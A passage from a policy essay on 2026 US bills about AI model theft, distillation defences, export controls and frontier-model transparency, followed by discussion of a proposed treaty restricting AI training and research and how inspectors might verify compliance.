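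The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would use sanctions and export controls against foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models. Huxiu said in July that the House of Representatives had passed it, but that is doubtful, because a congressman said in September that he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it.

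A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, was introduced on 22 October and was still in committee. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, it would have the government's standards institute work with companies to define distillation attacks and set out voluntary ways to prevent them. The institute would have six months to begin talks but no deadline for finishing the standards. If publication then took the full year the bill allows, the defences would be at least a year old when companies received them.

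Townhall describes three export-control proposals in the talks over the year-end defence bill, all concerning chips or chipmaking equipment. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), support for such controls grew in November after a scandal over links between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The Democrats had just won majorities in both houses, so their plans for AI may matter more than these proposals once the new Congress meets in January.

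Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to publish information about their most capable models, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. Saxena reports that its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. Each reviewer who examined a training method would be another person who might leak it. Lawmakers who want both secrecy and independent review would have to decide how to vet reviewers and how much reviewers can tell the public.

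### Limiting the research by treaty

The treaty that MIRI's researchers propose would restrict both large training runs and research on training efficiency. Barnett argues that without some limits on research, governments could probably restrain AI progress for only a few months. The restrictions would ideally cover only research that makes AI systems more capable in general, and leave narrower work alone. They would still end some research with civilian uses.

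Other countries would want proof that everyone was complying. For chips, inspectors could start with existing methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors could also track new chips from the factories that make them, since a secret data centre might escape notice but would still need chips from one of a few suppliers.

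Inspectors could then limit what the chips do without needing to read any code. One proposal would divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups couldn't exchange the large amounts of data that a big training run requires.

Such a limit would stop large runs much more effectively than it would stop research. A group of 128 chips would be ample for many experiments, since about half of the methods on Barnett's earlier list needed no more than eight H100s. To stop such experiments, inspectors would have to know what each small computation was for, and a researcher's first steps may not require a computer.

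Governments could monitor researchers instead. Barnett suggests keeping track of those who could advance the field and interviewing them regularly about their work. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower protections to be useful, and note that past agreements have relied on them. Relatively few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project unnoticed. But researchers could move to a country that refuses inspections, and states may not let foreign inspectors question staff in classified programmes. A government with no secret project would also have trouble proving that it had none.

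Secrecy also makes verification harder. To check that a data centre's owner had reported its work honestly, inspectors could repeat some of the calculations, but this might reveal the owner's training methods. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the check in a computing facility that both sides trust not to leak, and admit that building one would be difficult. A country that regards its methods as defence secrets would be especially reluctant to use such a facility.

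Interviews would also be much less useful if AI systems did most of the research. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective. A government could run thousands of copies of a capable model without hiring anyone, and inspectors would have to monitor every group of chips large enough to run such a model.
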